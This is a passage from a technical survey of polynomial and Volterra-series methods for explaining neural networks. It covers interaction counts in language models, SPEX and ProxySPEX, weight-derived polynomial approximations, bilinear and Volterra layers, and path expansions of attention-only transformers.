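where $\delta$ is a correction to the exponent. The quantity $\eta_k$ is the sum of all interactions of order $k$ divided by the sum of their absolute values. For moderate exponents this grows much more slowly than the number of possible sets of $k$ words. But if positive and negative interactions nearly cancel, $\eta_k$ is close to zero and the limit allows many more.

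The proof does not refer to the network's architecture. Ren and colleagues conclude that sparse interactions come from tasks in which a model must handle partly hidden inputs.

One study tested three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, on 1,000 sentences from a question-answering data set. It selected ten words in each sentence to mask or keep, which gives 1,024 possible interactions, and counted those at least 5% as strong as the strongest.

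| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of interactions counted | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Average theoretical limit | 198 | 293 | 184 |
| Sentences that satisfy assumption 2 | 90% | 85% | 87% |

On average, 3% to 5% of the possible interactions passed the threshold. The number varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT-1.3B. Sentences that violated the second assumption had more interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but still far fewer than the 1,024 possible. In the example sentences, interactions among many words were usually close to zero. The researchers did not use this result when they calculated the limit. They set $M = 9$, which for ten words excludes only the interaction among all ten.

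Random noise in the output makes high orders hard to measure. A Möbius coefficient of order $k$ adds and subtracts $2^k$ outputs, so if the noise is independent across outputs, its variance is $2^k$ times as large in the coefficient as in one output. At tenth order, the standard deviation of the noise is 32 times as large.

The same research group added OR interactions to describe redundant words with fewer terms, but this made the decomposition non-unique again. Since $x_4 \text{ OR } x_5 = x_4 + x_5 - x_4x_5$, one OR can replace three Möbius terms, and the outputs don't indicate which form is right. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tried to choose between such forms by searching for the shortest mixture of ANDs and ORs. When they ran the search twice on the same BERT model and sentence, starting from different initial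 values, the two lists of the 100 strongest interactions had only 21% in common.

Chen and colleagues propose favoring interactions that appear in several models trained for the same task. This makes the results more stable, and shared interactions are more likely to reflect the task. But an interaction found in only one model can be just as real, and may be what someone debugging that model needs to find.

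### Which words interact

*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measures interactions between pairs of tokens in GPT-2, which predicts the next token from earlier ones, and BERT, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. For English sentences of up to 50 tokens, the paper compares the effect of removing both tokens with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Because the tokens are removed from the intact sentence, each result also includes every higher-order interaction that contains the pair.

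Interactions were weaker when the two tokens were farther from each other or from the token being predicted. In BERT, tokens close together in the grammatical structure interacted more strongly than others at the same distance in the text, but this pattern was weaker in GPT-2. Parts of a fixed expression such as "break a leg", whose meaning does not follow from its words, interacted more strongly than average. In BERT this held at all distances, but in GPT-2 mainly at longer ones.

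### Longer texts

SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, searches for interactions in texts of up to about 2,000 words. A thousand words form almost 500,000 pairs and eight trillion sets of five, too many to examine one by one. SPEX avoids this by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large.

The algorithm chooses structured groups of masks for which the transformed outputs are sums over groups of coefficients. If one coefficient in a group is much larger than the rest, the sum is roughly equal to it. To identify the corresponding set of words, the algorithm repeats the measurement with certain words switched between present and masked. This reverses the sign of the coefficient or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words are in the set. An error-correcting code from digital communications then recovers the set from these signs, even if noise has corrupted some of them. The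 algorithm subtracts the coefficient from all the measurements and looks for the next one.

The table shows the share of output variance that different models explain over random masks. The first task uses a small classifier of film reviews, with words as inputs. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answers questions about a text, and the output is the log probability of its original answer. HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, uses sentences as inputs. DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic, uses words. Gaps mark fits that required too much computation.

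| Task and number of inputs | Order 1 | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 | Up to order 4 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | | 0.97 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | | | | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.53 | | | | 0.63 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | | | 0.58 |

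Interactions up to second order are nearly enough for the classifier on short reviews, but not for questions that combine several facts. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction that SPEX found was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators marked as necessary for the answer.

The orders in the table are Fourier orders, which understate how many words must occur together. For an AND of three words under random masking, 43% of the variance is first-order, 43% second-order and 14% third-order. A second-order model would therefore explain 86% of the variance, even though the output depends on all three words being present. Likewise, a score of 0.93 at second order does not mean that the classifier combines words only in pairs.

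Kang and colleagues report that most of the interactions they found involved fewer than five inputs. However, they set the error-correcting code to handle sets of up to about five inputs, so the search would have missed much larger ones. On the longest reviews, SPEX used an average of 82 coefficients, fewer than the number of words, and left 29% of the variance unexplained. That variance could come from higher-order interactions or from many weak interactions that the method could not detect.

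SPEX needed about 43,000 runs of the model for a text of 1,000 words or more. ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it uses another regularity, which is that large interactions tend to be nested. Each Fourier coefficient belongs to a set of inputs. Butler and colleagues took the sets with the largest coefficients for film reviews and captioned images, removed one input at a time from each, and found that on average more than 80% of the smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. Decision trees suit such nested interactions because they add one input after another. ProxySPEX therefore fits a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees.

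On these two tasks, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, and roughly 200 coefficients were enough. It did poorly on artificial functions made of fifth-order products with no lower-order parts.

The nesting partly reflects the choice of expansion. An AND of $k$ words has Fourier coefficients of equal size for all $2^k$ subsets, so it is perfectly nested even if no smaller group of words has any effect on its own. Nesting reduces the computation needed for the search, but it does not show that a model builds large interactions out of smaller ones.

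### Masked text as evidence

A text with half its words replaced by placeholders is unlike anything people write, so a model's response to it may be a poor guide to how the model handles normal text. Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they used kernels measured with noise stimuli to predict responses to natural scenes.

The random masks used to score SPEX make this problem severe. In a text of 1,000 words, these masks leave about 500 in place, with a standard deviation of 16, so the intact text is more than 30 standard deviations from the average. As with a Wiener series, an expansion can be accurate on average over the masks and still be inaccurate on the one input the researcher wants to explain.

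Ren and colleagues reply that partly hidden inputs are common in practice and that a well-trained model should handle them, becoming more confident as more of the input is visible. Their models' average confidence rose this way for 85% to 90% of the sentences. The argument is more convincing for images, where one object often hides part of another, than for text, where deleting words also breaks the grammar. A steady rise in the average output also does not show that the model treats a placeholder as missing information, since the placeholder may have its own effects.

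A different response is to test the explanation close to the intact text. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX and a method that scores each input separately to choose a limited number of inputs to mask. Masking the inputs chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more. So the interactions that ProxySPEX estimated from heavily masked text were also useful when fewer words were missing.

MacLeod and colleagues avoid placeholders by replacing a word with a real one drawn from a reference distribution, such as the words found at that position in other texts. If the replacements are drawn independently, the resulting text is incoherent. Drawing them together from the same text keeps them coherent, but it also brings back the correlations that prevent a clean division of the variance.

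Researchers can also use masking just to find candidate interactions, then test those on readable text. In the trolley problem from the first section, for example, the test replaced the four interacting words with synonyms.

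## Polynomial versions of feedforward and convolutional networks

Researchers can compute expansions by interacting tokens from a network's outputs alone. They often have its weights too, and can use them to calculate polynomial coefficients for feedforward layers directly, much as Narayanan calculated an amplifier's distortion from the properties of its transistors.

### Kernels from a trained network's weights

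Wray and Green (1994), in *Calculation of the Volterra kernels of non-linear dynamic systems*, were looking for a way to find the Volterra kernels of a system of unknown order. They trained a small neural network to imitate the system, then calculated the kernels from the network's weights. The network receives the present input and a fixed number of past ones. Each of its $M$ hidden units forms a weighted sum of these inputs, adds a bias and applies the function $\tanh$, and the output is a weighted sum of the results:

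$$y(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i \tanh\Big(b_i + \sum_j w_i(j)\,x(t-j)\Big).$$

Each hidden unit is a Wiener model, a filter followed by a static nonlinearity. Let $a_{n,i}$ be the coefficient of degree $n$ in the Taylor series of $\tanh$ around $b_i$. Multiplying out the powers and collecting equal products gives

$$h_n(j_1,\dots,j_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i\,a_{n,i}\,w_i(j_1)\,w_i(j_2)\cdots w_i(j_n).$$

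The formula gives any entry of any kernel without estimating the others. It also has the low-rank form of the tensor methods described earlier, with rank at most $M$. All orders share the same $M$ filters, so changing one filter generally alters every kernel.

The biases are essential because the expansion of $\tanh$ around zero has only odd powers, so a network without biases could not imitate a squarer. At first, Wray and Green expanded $\tanh$ around zero and then multiplied out the powers of bias plus signal. This fails if a bias is larger than $\pi/2$, the radius of convergence, so they expanded around the bias instead. The series for a unit then converges as long as its weighted sum, without the bias, stays below $\sqrt{b_i^2 + \pi^2/4}$ in absolute value. The kernels therefore always exist, but their sum can still diverge for strong inputs.

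The test system was a filter followed by a squarer, a type that Korenberg and Hunter had also used. The network received the 50 most recent inputs and learned from 4,000 samples of noise. Its second-order kernel was closer to the true one than the kernel from Korenberg and Hunter's method, which corrects for correlations in the input, and its predictions for new noise nearly matched the true output. This was a single simulated system, and the kernels are only as good as the network's fit to the system. Two networks that fit a recording equally well can have different high-order kernels if those orders have little effect on the response to the recorded inputs.

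The idea is still used. *Model discovery to link neural activity to behavioral tasks* applies it to neurons, as described earlier, and *MIMO Volterra kernel recovery in the frequency domain using neural networks* applies it to systems with several inputs and outputs.

### Taylor expansion through many layers

*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) extends the calculation to networks with any number of hidden layers. It replaces each activation function with its Taylor polynomial and multiplies out the layers one by one. Because composing polynomials multiplies their degrees, four hidden layers with cubic approximations produce a polynomial of degree 81.

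The coefficients follow from the composition rule, but with several variables each coefficient can have many contributions. For example, multiplying an $x_1x_2$ term by an $x_1x_3$ term contributes to the coefficient of $x_1^2x_2x_3$, and this is one of eleven ways to divide the factors $x_1, x_1, x_2, x_3$ into groups. Morala and colleagues compute these divisions once for each pattern and reuse them by renaming the variables. They also drop every term above a chosen total degree at each layer, because a network trained on simple relationships should have small high-degree coefficients.

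NN2Poly approximates each activation with a truncated Taylor series around zero, which also distorts the low-degree coefficients when biases are large. Suppose a neuron has a bias of 1. There, $\tanh$ has slope 0.42, but its cubic approximation $x - x^3/3$ has slope zero, so the neuron's linear term would disappear. Expanding around the bias, as Wray and Green did, would prevent this.

Morala and colleagues instead constrain the network during training. They scale the inputs to lie between −1 and 1 and require the absolute weights into each hidden neuron, including its bias, to sum to one. Since the outputs of $\tanh$ also lie between −1 and 1, every hidden neuron then receives a value in that range, where the cubic approximation is off by at most 0.095. They tested this on data generated from $4x_1 - 3x_2x_3$ with a little noise, using networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. The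 constraint kept the neurons' inputs closer to the range in which the Taylor polynomial is accurate. Averaged over ten networks, the two largest coefficients were those of $x_2x_3$ and $x_1$, the two terms in the generating formula. However, the constraint can make training slower and less effective, and someone explaining an existing network cannot impose it afterwards.

Convolutional networks are closer to the classical setting, because shifting their input shifts their output, which is the spatial version of time invariance. In *Toward Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Volterra Convolution Perspective* (2021), Li, Zhou and colleagues derive rules for merging the kernels of successive layers into what they call proxy kernels. In the simplest case, two linear filters of width three merge into one of width five. They argue that a finite number of proxy kernels can approximate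 most convolutional networks.

Many of these networks use ReLU, which has no Taylor expansion at its corner, so the polynomial has to come from a fit over some range of inputs. Li and colleagues give methods for only the constant and first-order kernels. One method calculates them from the weights, and another infers them when the weights are unavailable.

### Least-squares polynomials from the weights

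Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, assume Gaussian inputs and use the polynomial with the smallest mean squared error instead of a Taylor series. This is Wiener's construction, except that they calculate the necessary averages from the weights instead of measuring them with noise inputs.

ReLU is a good example because it lacks a Taylor series at zero but has a Wiener series. Let $x$ be Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. Since ReLU equals $x/2 + |x|/2$, its only odd term is $x/2$, and its series is

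$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0.399 + 0.5\,x + 0.199\,(x^2-1) - 0.0166\,(x^4 - 6x^2 + 3) + \dots$$

The variances of these terms add up to the total variance of the output, $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2\pi} = 0.341$. The linear term has variance $\tfrac14$ (73% of the total), the quadratic $\tfrac{1}{4\pi}$ (23%) and the quartic $\tfrac{1}{48\pi}$ (2%).

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) contains a calculation that confirms the first two shares. It considers two Gaussian inputs with correlation $\rho$ and averages the product of their ReLU outputs, which gives

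$$\frac{1}{2\pi} + \frac{\rho}{4} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\pi} + \dots$$

The first term is the square of the mean output. The coefficients of $\rho$ and $\rho^2$ are the variances of the linear and quadratic terms.

The shares are the same for every input variance $s$, because doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output. But the coefficients depend on $s$; for example, the coefficient of $x^2$ in the best quadratic is $0.199/\sqrt{s}$. Like any Wiener model, this quadratic can be far off for rare inputs. At $s = 1$, it gives 2.7 for an input of −5, where ReLU gives zero.

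The shares change considerably if the input's mean is not zero. The table gives the mean in standard deviations. A neuron's bias shifts this mean, so the lower rows describe neurons that are rarely active.

| Mean input | Share of inputs that activate the neuron | Linear | Quadratic | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| −1 | 16% | 37% | 43% | 20% |
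| −2 | 2% | 9% | 26% | 65% |

A layer can also be more or less linear than its neurons, because the neurons' terms can cancel. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $|x|$, which has no linear part.

The best linear approximation of a whole layer $W_2\,\phi(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$ has the weight matrix $W_2 D W_1$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ contains each neuron's average slope. The average slope of a ReLU is the probability that it is active. The researcher can therefore compute the approximation from only the weights and the mean and covariance of the inputs.

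The quadratic approximation also needs averages of the form $\mathbb{E}[g(X)\,Y_1Y_2]$, where $X$ is the input to one neuron, $g$ is the activation function, and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are two of the layer's inputs. Belrose and Rigg split each $Y_i$ into a part that depends linearly on $X$ and a residual, $Y_i = \alpha_i + \beta_iX + \epsilon_i$. For Gaussian variables the residuals are independent of $X$, so multiplying out gives

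$$\mathbb{E}[g(X)Y_1Y_2] = \beta_1\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}[g(X)X^2] + (\alpha_1\beta_2+\alpha_2\beta_1)\,\mathbb{E}[g(X)X] + \big(\alpha_1\alpha_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[g(X)].$$

Each remaining average involves only one variable, so it is easy to compute. The paper's version of this formula lacks the plus sign in the last bracket, so that $\alpha_1\alpha_2$ multiplies the covariance. To see that this is a mistake, let $g = 1$, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be the same variable, independent of $X$, with mean zero and variance one. The average is then 1, but the version without the plus sign gives 0. The paper's general derivation gives the correct formula.

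### A quadratic version of a digit classifier

Belrose and Rigg applied the method to a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on the MNIST dataset of small handwritten digit images. They used a mixture with one Gaussian per digit, matched to the mean and covariance of the real images, instead of a single Gaussian. By the end of training, a quadratic polynomial explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on images drawn from this mixture.

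Even here, they could not compute the quadratic entirely in closed form. An image has 784 pixels, which form 307,720 distinct products, and the covariance matrix of these products has about 95 billion entries. They therefore calculated the coefficients for independent pixels of equal variance, where the matrix is diagonal, and then adjusted them by gradient descent on simulated images.

Belrose and Rigg also repeated the fit at different stages of training. The error of the linear approximation began to rise sharply somewhere between steps 500 and 1,000 and continued to do so until about step 4,000, while the quadratic error stayed nearly constant. They conclude that the network first learned linear features and then largely quadratic ones. Both errors fell in the first few hundred steps, which would mean the network was becoming simpler. But this early drop disappeared when they compared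 the output probabilities instead of the raw outputs, so it may depend on the choice of error measure.

A test on real images provides evidence that the approximation captures features the network uses. The linear approximation has a 784 × 10 matrix of coefficients, with one column for each digit. Belrose and Rigg found the directions in pixel space that most affect this matrix's output and removed them from every test image. Removing four directions lowered the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten lowered it nearly to chance, though people could still read the digits. The approximations' accuracy fell along with the network's.

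The method does not extend easily to higher degrees. For a layer with $k$ inputs and $d$ neurons, a polynomial of degree $n$ requires a tensor with $dk^n$ entries, and Belrose and Rigg consider degree two the practical limit for large models. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, so even degree two requires 1.8 billion entries, about fifteen times the number of parameters in the whole model.

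They argue that the Gaussian assumption, because it uses only the mean and covariance, keeps the polynomial from fitting peculiarities of a particular data set. When the assumption is too restrictive, they recommend starting from the Gaussian solution and adjusting it on real data.

### Tests on transformers

Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work, but other researchers have fitted simple functions to the inputs and outputs of transformer layers. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) uses linear maps to replace whole blocks, including both the attention layer and the MLP. In GPT-2, a linear map explained about 95% of the variance. In the larger Mistral 7B, it explained 17% for the first block and 93% for the last.

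*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) studies only the MLPs in GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m. The share of variance that a linear map explains varies irregularly from layer to layer. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same size and activation function, but their profiles differ sharply, so the linearity of a layer depends on what it learned in training. The paper also tests adding a quadratic part of rank 16 to the linear map. This requires only 4% more computation, whereas the full quadratic for one layer would be larger than the whole model.

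Explaining most of the variance does not guarantee that a model still works. In another experiment from *Variance Is Not Importance*, the eight directions with the most variance accounted for 95% of it, but keeping only those eight raised the perplexity from 47 to 3,441. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token.) The same caution applies to *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), which reduces the inputs to the 50 directions with the most variance before fitting polynomials of degree two to seven to the nonlinear part of GPT-2 small's MLPs.

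The directions with little variance cause a second problem, familiar from the identification of circuits and neurons. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) fits linear maps to MLPs using 10,000 tokens of text and reports condition numbers of $10^7$ to $10^8$ for transformer activations, so the activations vary at least ten million times as much in some directions as in others. Ordinary text hardly determines the coefficients for the weakest directions, so the fit includes a small penalty that keeps these coefficients from becoming very large.

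Approximations that are accurate for single layers can also be inaccurate when combined. Replacing the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map increased perplexity by only 1.71. But when *Variance Is Not Importance* replaced five blocks one after another, the share of variance explained fell from 94% to 60% and perplexity rose by 151. Each replacement adds its own error and also changes the distribution of inputs to later blocks.

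Two ReLUs in a row show how this happens. The second normally changes nothing, because the first never outputs a negative number. For Gaussian input with variance one, the best-fitting line for the pair is therefore $0.5x + 0.4$, the same as for a single ReLU. If this line replaces the first ReLU, 21% of the second ReLU's inputs become negative. The best-fitting line for the second ReLU on these inputs has a slope of 0.79 instead of 1, so the two lines together have a slope of 0.39 instead of 0.5.

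### Bilinear layers

An alternative is to build the network from polynomials in the first place. Wray and Green had suggested this for their small networks, with a fourth-degree polynomial in place of $\tanh$. In many current transformers, the MLP is a gated linear unit, which multiplies two linear functions of its input entry by entry after applying a nonlinearity to one of them. Without that nonlinearity, it becomes a bilinear layer,

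$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx),$$

where $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. A final matrix then mixes the entries of $g$. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Sharkey with the proposal, made in 2023, that such layers would be easier to interpret.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, developed the analysis further. Entry $a$ of the layer is the product of two weighted sums, so it equals $x^{\mathsf T}(w_a v_a^{\mathsf T})\,x$, where $w_a$ and $v_a$ are rows of $W$ and $V$. Any output direction, such as the score for the digit 5, is a weighted sum of these entries and therefore has its own matrix $Q$ of weights on pairs of inputs. This matrix is a second-order kernel, and averaging it with its transpose makes it symmetric. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ then give

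$$x^{\mathsf T}Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2.$$

The sum has the same form as the textbook model of a complex cell, with suppressive filters where $\lambda_i$ is negative. Rust and colleagues needed tens of thousands of spikes per cell to find such filters, but here they can be computed from the weights alone. Biases can be included by adding a constant 1 to the inputs, which turns the linear and constant terms into products with that 1.

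Pearce and colleagues trained small bilinear networks on MNIST. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two detected the lower part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Retraining the network produced similar strongest eigenvectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. In networks that overfitted, the eigenvectors put weight on isolated pixels near the edge of the digits, and adding noise to the training images produced more digit-like patterns.

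They also tried a puzzle in which the solver must work out the rule a classifier has learned. The classifier outputs "true" if an image resembles a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. In a bilinear network trained on this task, one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector matched the hidden picture. Squaring $v_i\cdot x$ removes its sign, so a single eigenvector can detect both the picture and its negative. The original puzzle used a conventional network, to which the method does not apply.

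In a language model, Pearce and colleagues combined the analysis with dictionaries of features learned from the model's activations. They found a small circuit in which the word "not" reverses the sentiment expected of the next word. They also report that bilinear layers did better than ReLU layers in earlier language-modelling tests and nearly as well as the gated units in common use. In their own comparison, bilinear layers reached the same loss for equal training time and a marginally higher loss for equal data.

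### Volterra networks

Some networks use higher degrees or multiply inputs from different positions. Yun, Krim and Bao (2026), in *Learning with Volterra Neural Networks*, replace the filters of a convolutional network with

$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{p}\sum_{i=1}^{M_r} \gamma_{r,i}\,(w_{r,i}\cdot x)^r.$$

Each order $r$ has its own filters, unlike in Wray and Green's formula, so training can change the quadratic part without changing the cubic part. In DnCNN, an image-denoising network, the new layers reduced the number of parameters from 0.55 to 0.37 million and slightly improved image quality, from 30.31 to 30.45 decibels. In an image classifier of about 23 million parameters, they raised accuracy from 81.3% to 81.6%. Higher orders helped more in recognising actions in videos, where adding the third order raised accuracy from 86.5% to 90.0% but also increased the number of parameters from 7.7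 to 12.2 million.

*Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (Mohseni, Duffield and Wong, 2026) uses Volterra layers to predict functions from scattered measurements. It approximates a second-order kernel by $R$ products of two filters each. Including the linear part, this takes $2R+1$ ordinary convolutions per step, which existing software computes efficiently.

The largest of these networks generate images. A diffusion model starts with noise and repeatedly estimates the clean image behind it. In *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold*, Roheda, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out that the best possible estimate can be written as a Volterra series in the noisy image, whose kernels depend on the distribution of clean images. This series converges only for sufficiently weak inputs.

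The limit can exclude most inputs. Suppose the image is a single number that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the model receives $z = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance one. The best estimate of $x$ is $\tanh\big(tz/(1-t)^2\big)$, so the series converges only if $|z| < \tfrac{\pi}{2}(1-t)^2/t$. Halfway through the process, at $t = 0.5$, 29% of noisy inputs exceed this limit, and at $t = 0.9$ nearly all do. Roheda and colleagues therefore avoid the series and prove that other polynomials can approximate the best estimate over the range of realistic images.

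Their network divides an image into patches and contains two kinds of quadratic layer. One multiplies the same feature at different patches, so it raises both the degree and the number of interacting patches. The other multiplies different features within a patch. Together they replace a transformer's attention layers and MLPs. The table compares the network with JiT, a transformer trained with the same recipe, by Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

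| Model size | Parameters, JiT | Parameters, Volterra | FID, JiT | FID, Volterra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 131 million | 119 million | 3.66 | 3.41 |
| L | 459 million | 391 million | 2.36 | 2.14 |
| H | 953 million | 787 million | 1.86 | 1.63 |
| G | 2 billion | 1.6 billion | 1.82 | 1.48 |

At the smallest size, replacing only the attention layers lowered the score from 3.66 to 3.54 (lower is better), and replacing the MLPs as well lowered it to 3.41. A diffusion model that relies on separately trained components still does better, at 1.13. These results are evidence that polynomial layers are strong enough for practical use, at least for images.

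### What returns when layers are stacked

A single quadratic layer avoids several of the classical difficulties with Volterra series. Its series has only one or two orders, so it always converges and has no remainder. The weights determine its symmetric kernel exactly, without noise experiments, and low-rank factors keep the number of parameters manageable.

Choosing which terms to keep still requires a reference distribution. Pearce and colleagues rank eigenvectors by the size of their eigenvalues, which is appropriate if the inputs vary equally in all directions. Suppose one eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 1 but the inputs along it have a variance of only 0.01, while another has an eigenvalue of 0.1 and an input variance of 1. For independent Gaussian inputs, the second contributes a hundred times as much variance to the output, so keeping only the term with the largest eigenvalue would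 discard almost all of the output variance from these two terms.

Multiplying out the layers also makes the number of coefficients unmanageable again. A quadratic form in 512 inputs has 131,328 distinct coefficients. Feeding one such layer into another gives a polynomial of degree four with 2.9 billion possible coefficients per output, and a third layer gives degree eight and about $10^{17}$. Roheda and colleagues prove that $L$ of their layers can represent every polynomial of degree up to $2^L$ in the compressed patch, but the number of parameters per layer in their proof grows with the square of the number of coefficients, which they do not regard as practical. A trained stack of ordinary width represents only a small part of this class. Its weights describe that part compactly, but analyzing each layer's eigenvectors does not give the kernels of the whole stack.

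High degrees also make the output extremely sensitive to the size of the input. In a stack of ten quadratic layers, doubling the input multiplies the highest-degree term by $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$. Roheda and colleagues start training with each layer's contribution switched off, scale down the quadratic parts, and normalise the vectors before every layer. Because of the normalisation, the complete network is no longer a polynomial.

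## Path expansions of transformers

Layers are much easier to multiply out if each one is linear in its input vectors. Elhage and colleagues make the layers linear by studying small attention-only transformers, leaving normalisation out of the equations, and holding the attention patterns fixed. The expansion then has degree one at any depth, and its terms differ only in their route through the heads.

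### Multiplying out two layers

Let $x_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$, and let $A^h_{ij}$ be the weight that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$. No nonlinearity comes between a head's value matrix and its output matrix, so their product, $W^h$, can replace both. After the first layer, the residual stream is

$$x'_i = x_i + \sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,W^h x_j.$$

The second layer, with heads $g$, does the same to $x'$. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

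$$x''_i = x_i + \sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}W^hx_j + \sum_g\sum_j A^g_{ij}W^gx_j + \sum_{g,h}\sum_j (A^gA^h)_{ij}\,W^gW^hx_j.$$

The model's final matrix turns each term into logits. The first term is the direct path, which skips both layers. The next two sums contain the paths through a single head, and the last sum contains the paths through one head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair of heads a virtual attention head, because it acts like one head with the matrix $W^gW^h$ and the attention pattern $A^gA^h$. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

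The derivation works only if the attention patterns are constants. The second layer computes its queries and keys from $x'$, so $A^g$ depends on the outputs of the first-layer heads, and the softmax prevents that dependence from being split into a sum. The expansion therefore combines matrices that are the same for every text with patterns that are recorded on one text and apply only to it.

### What the terms contain

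The direct path can use only the current token to predict the next one. In trained models, it often captures token pairs that don't follow from general grammatical rules, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

In a one-layer model, a path through a head links three tokens: the present token, an earlier token the head attends to, and a possible next token whose logit the head raises or lowers. One matrix gives the attention score for every pair of present and earlier tokens, and another gives the effect of every earlier token on every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries, which is too many for anyone to keep in mind, though a researcher can look up any one of them.

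This structure explains some of the models' mistakes. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the present token, "in" or "at", affects how strongly the head attends to "keep" but not which next tokens "keep" promotes.

Most heads in these small models copy earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues test for copying using the eigenvalues of the matrix that maps earlier tokens to next-token logits. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy, although the test can misclassify unusual matrices.

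### Counting paths

In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a path of order $n$ uses $n$ of the layers and one head in each of them. The number of such paths is

$$\binom{12}{n}12^n.$$

| Path order | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| 11 | 8.9 trillion |
| 12 | 8.9 trillion |
| All orders | $13^{12}$, or 23.3 trillion |

The average path passes through 11 heads. Treating all the heads in a layer as one component gives the same model only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ paths, with an average order of six. The typical path length therefore depends on what counts as a component.

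Path order is also a poor guide to degree once the attention patterns vary with the text again. If attention had no softmax and simply multiplied query, key and value, each layer could triple the degree, for a maximum of $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ after twelve layers. Even a path of order one, from the embedding straight to a head in the last layer, could have degree 354,295, because the query and key each contain the results of eleven earlier layers.

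### One function with different path orders

Consider a network whose residual stream is a single number and whose two layers each add a fixed multiple of what they receive. With multiples of 2 and 0, the network multiplies its input by $(1+2)(1+0) = 3$. With multiples of 1 and 0.5, it multiplies its input by $(1+1)(1+0.5)$, which is also 3. The paths are different:

| Network | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
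|---|---|---|---|
| $(1+2)(1+0)$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $(1+1)(1+0.5)$ | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

No input–output experiment can distinguish the two networks, just as none can locate a delay within a cascade. Path order is therefore a property of the weights and not of the function they compute. Transformers can have the same ambiguity, because a head that attends only to the present token adds a fixed linear function of its input. Researchers can calculate a model's paths exactly from its weights, but a retrained model could do the same task through paths of a different order. Symmetric Volterra kernels do not have this ambiguity, because the function determines them.

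### Removing all paths above a chosen order

A researcher cannot switch off the paths of order two by deleting heads, because the same heads also carry paths of order one. Calculating trillions of terms separately is not feasible either. Elhage and colleagues solve this by running the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with these patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place.
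3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run.
4. Repeat the third step to include one more order each time.

The second network above shows why this works. With an input of 1, its forced runs are as follows.

| Forced run | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Output | Orders included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 and 1 |
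| Third | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0, 1 and 2 |

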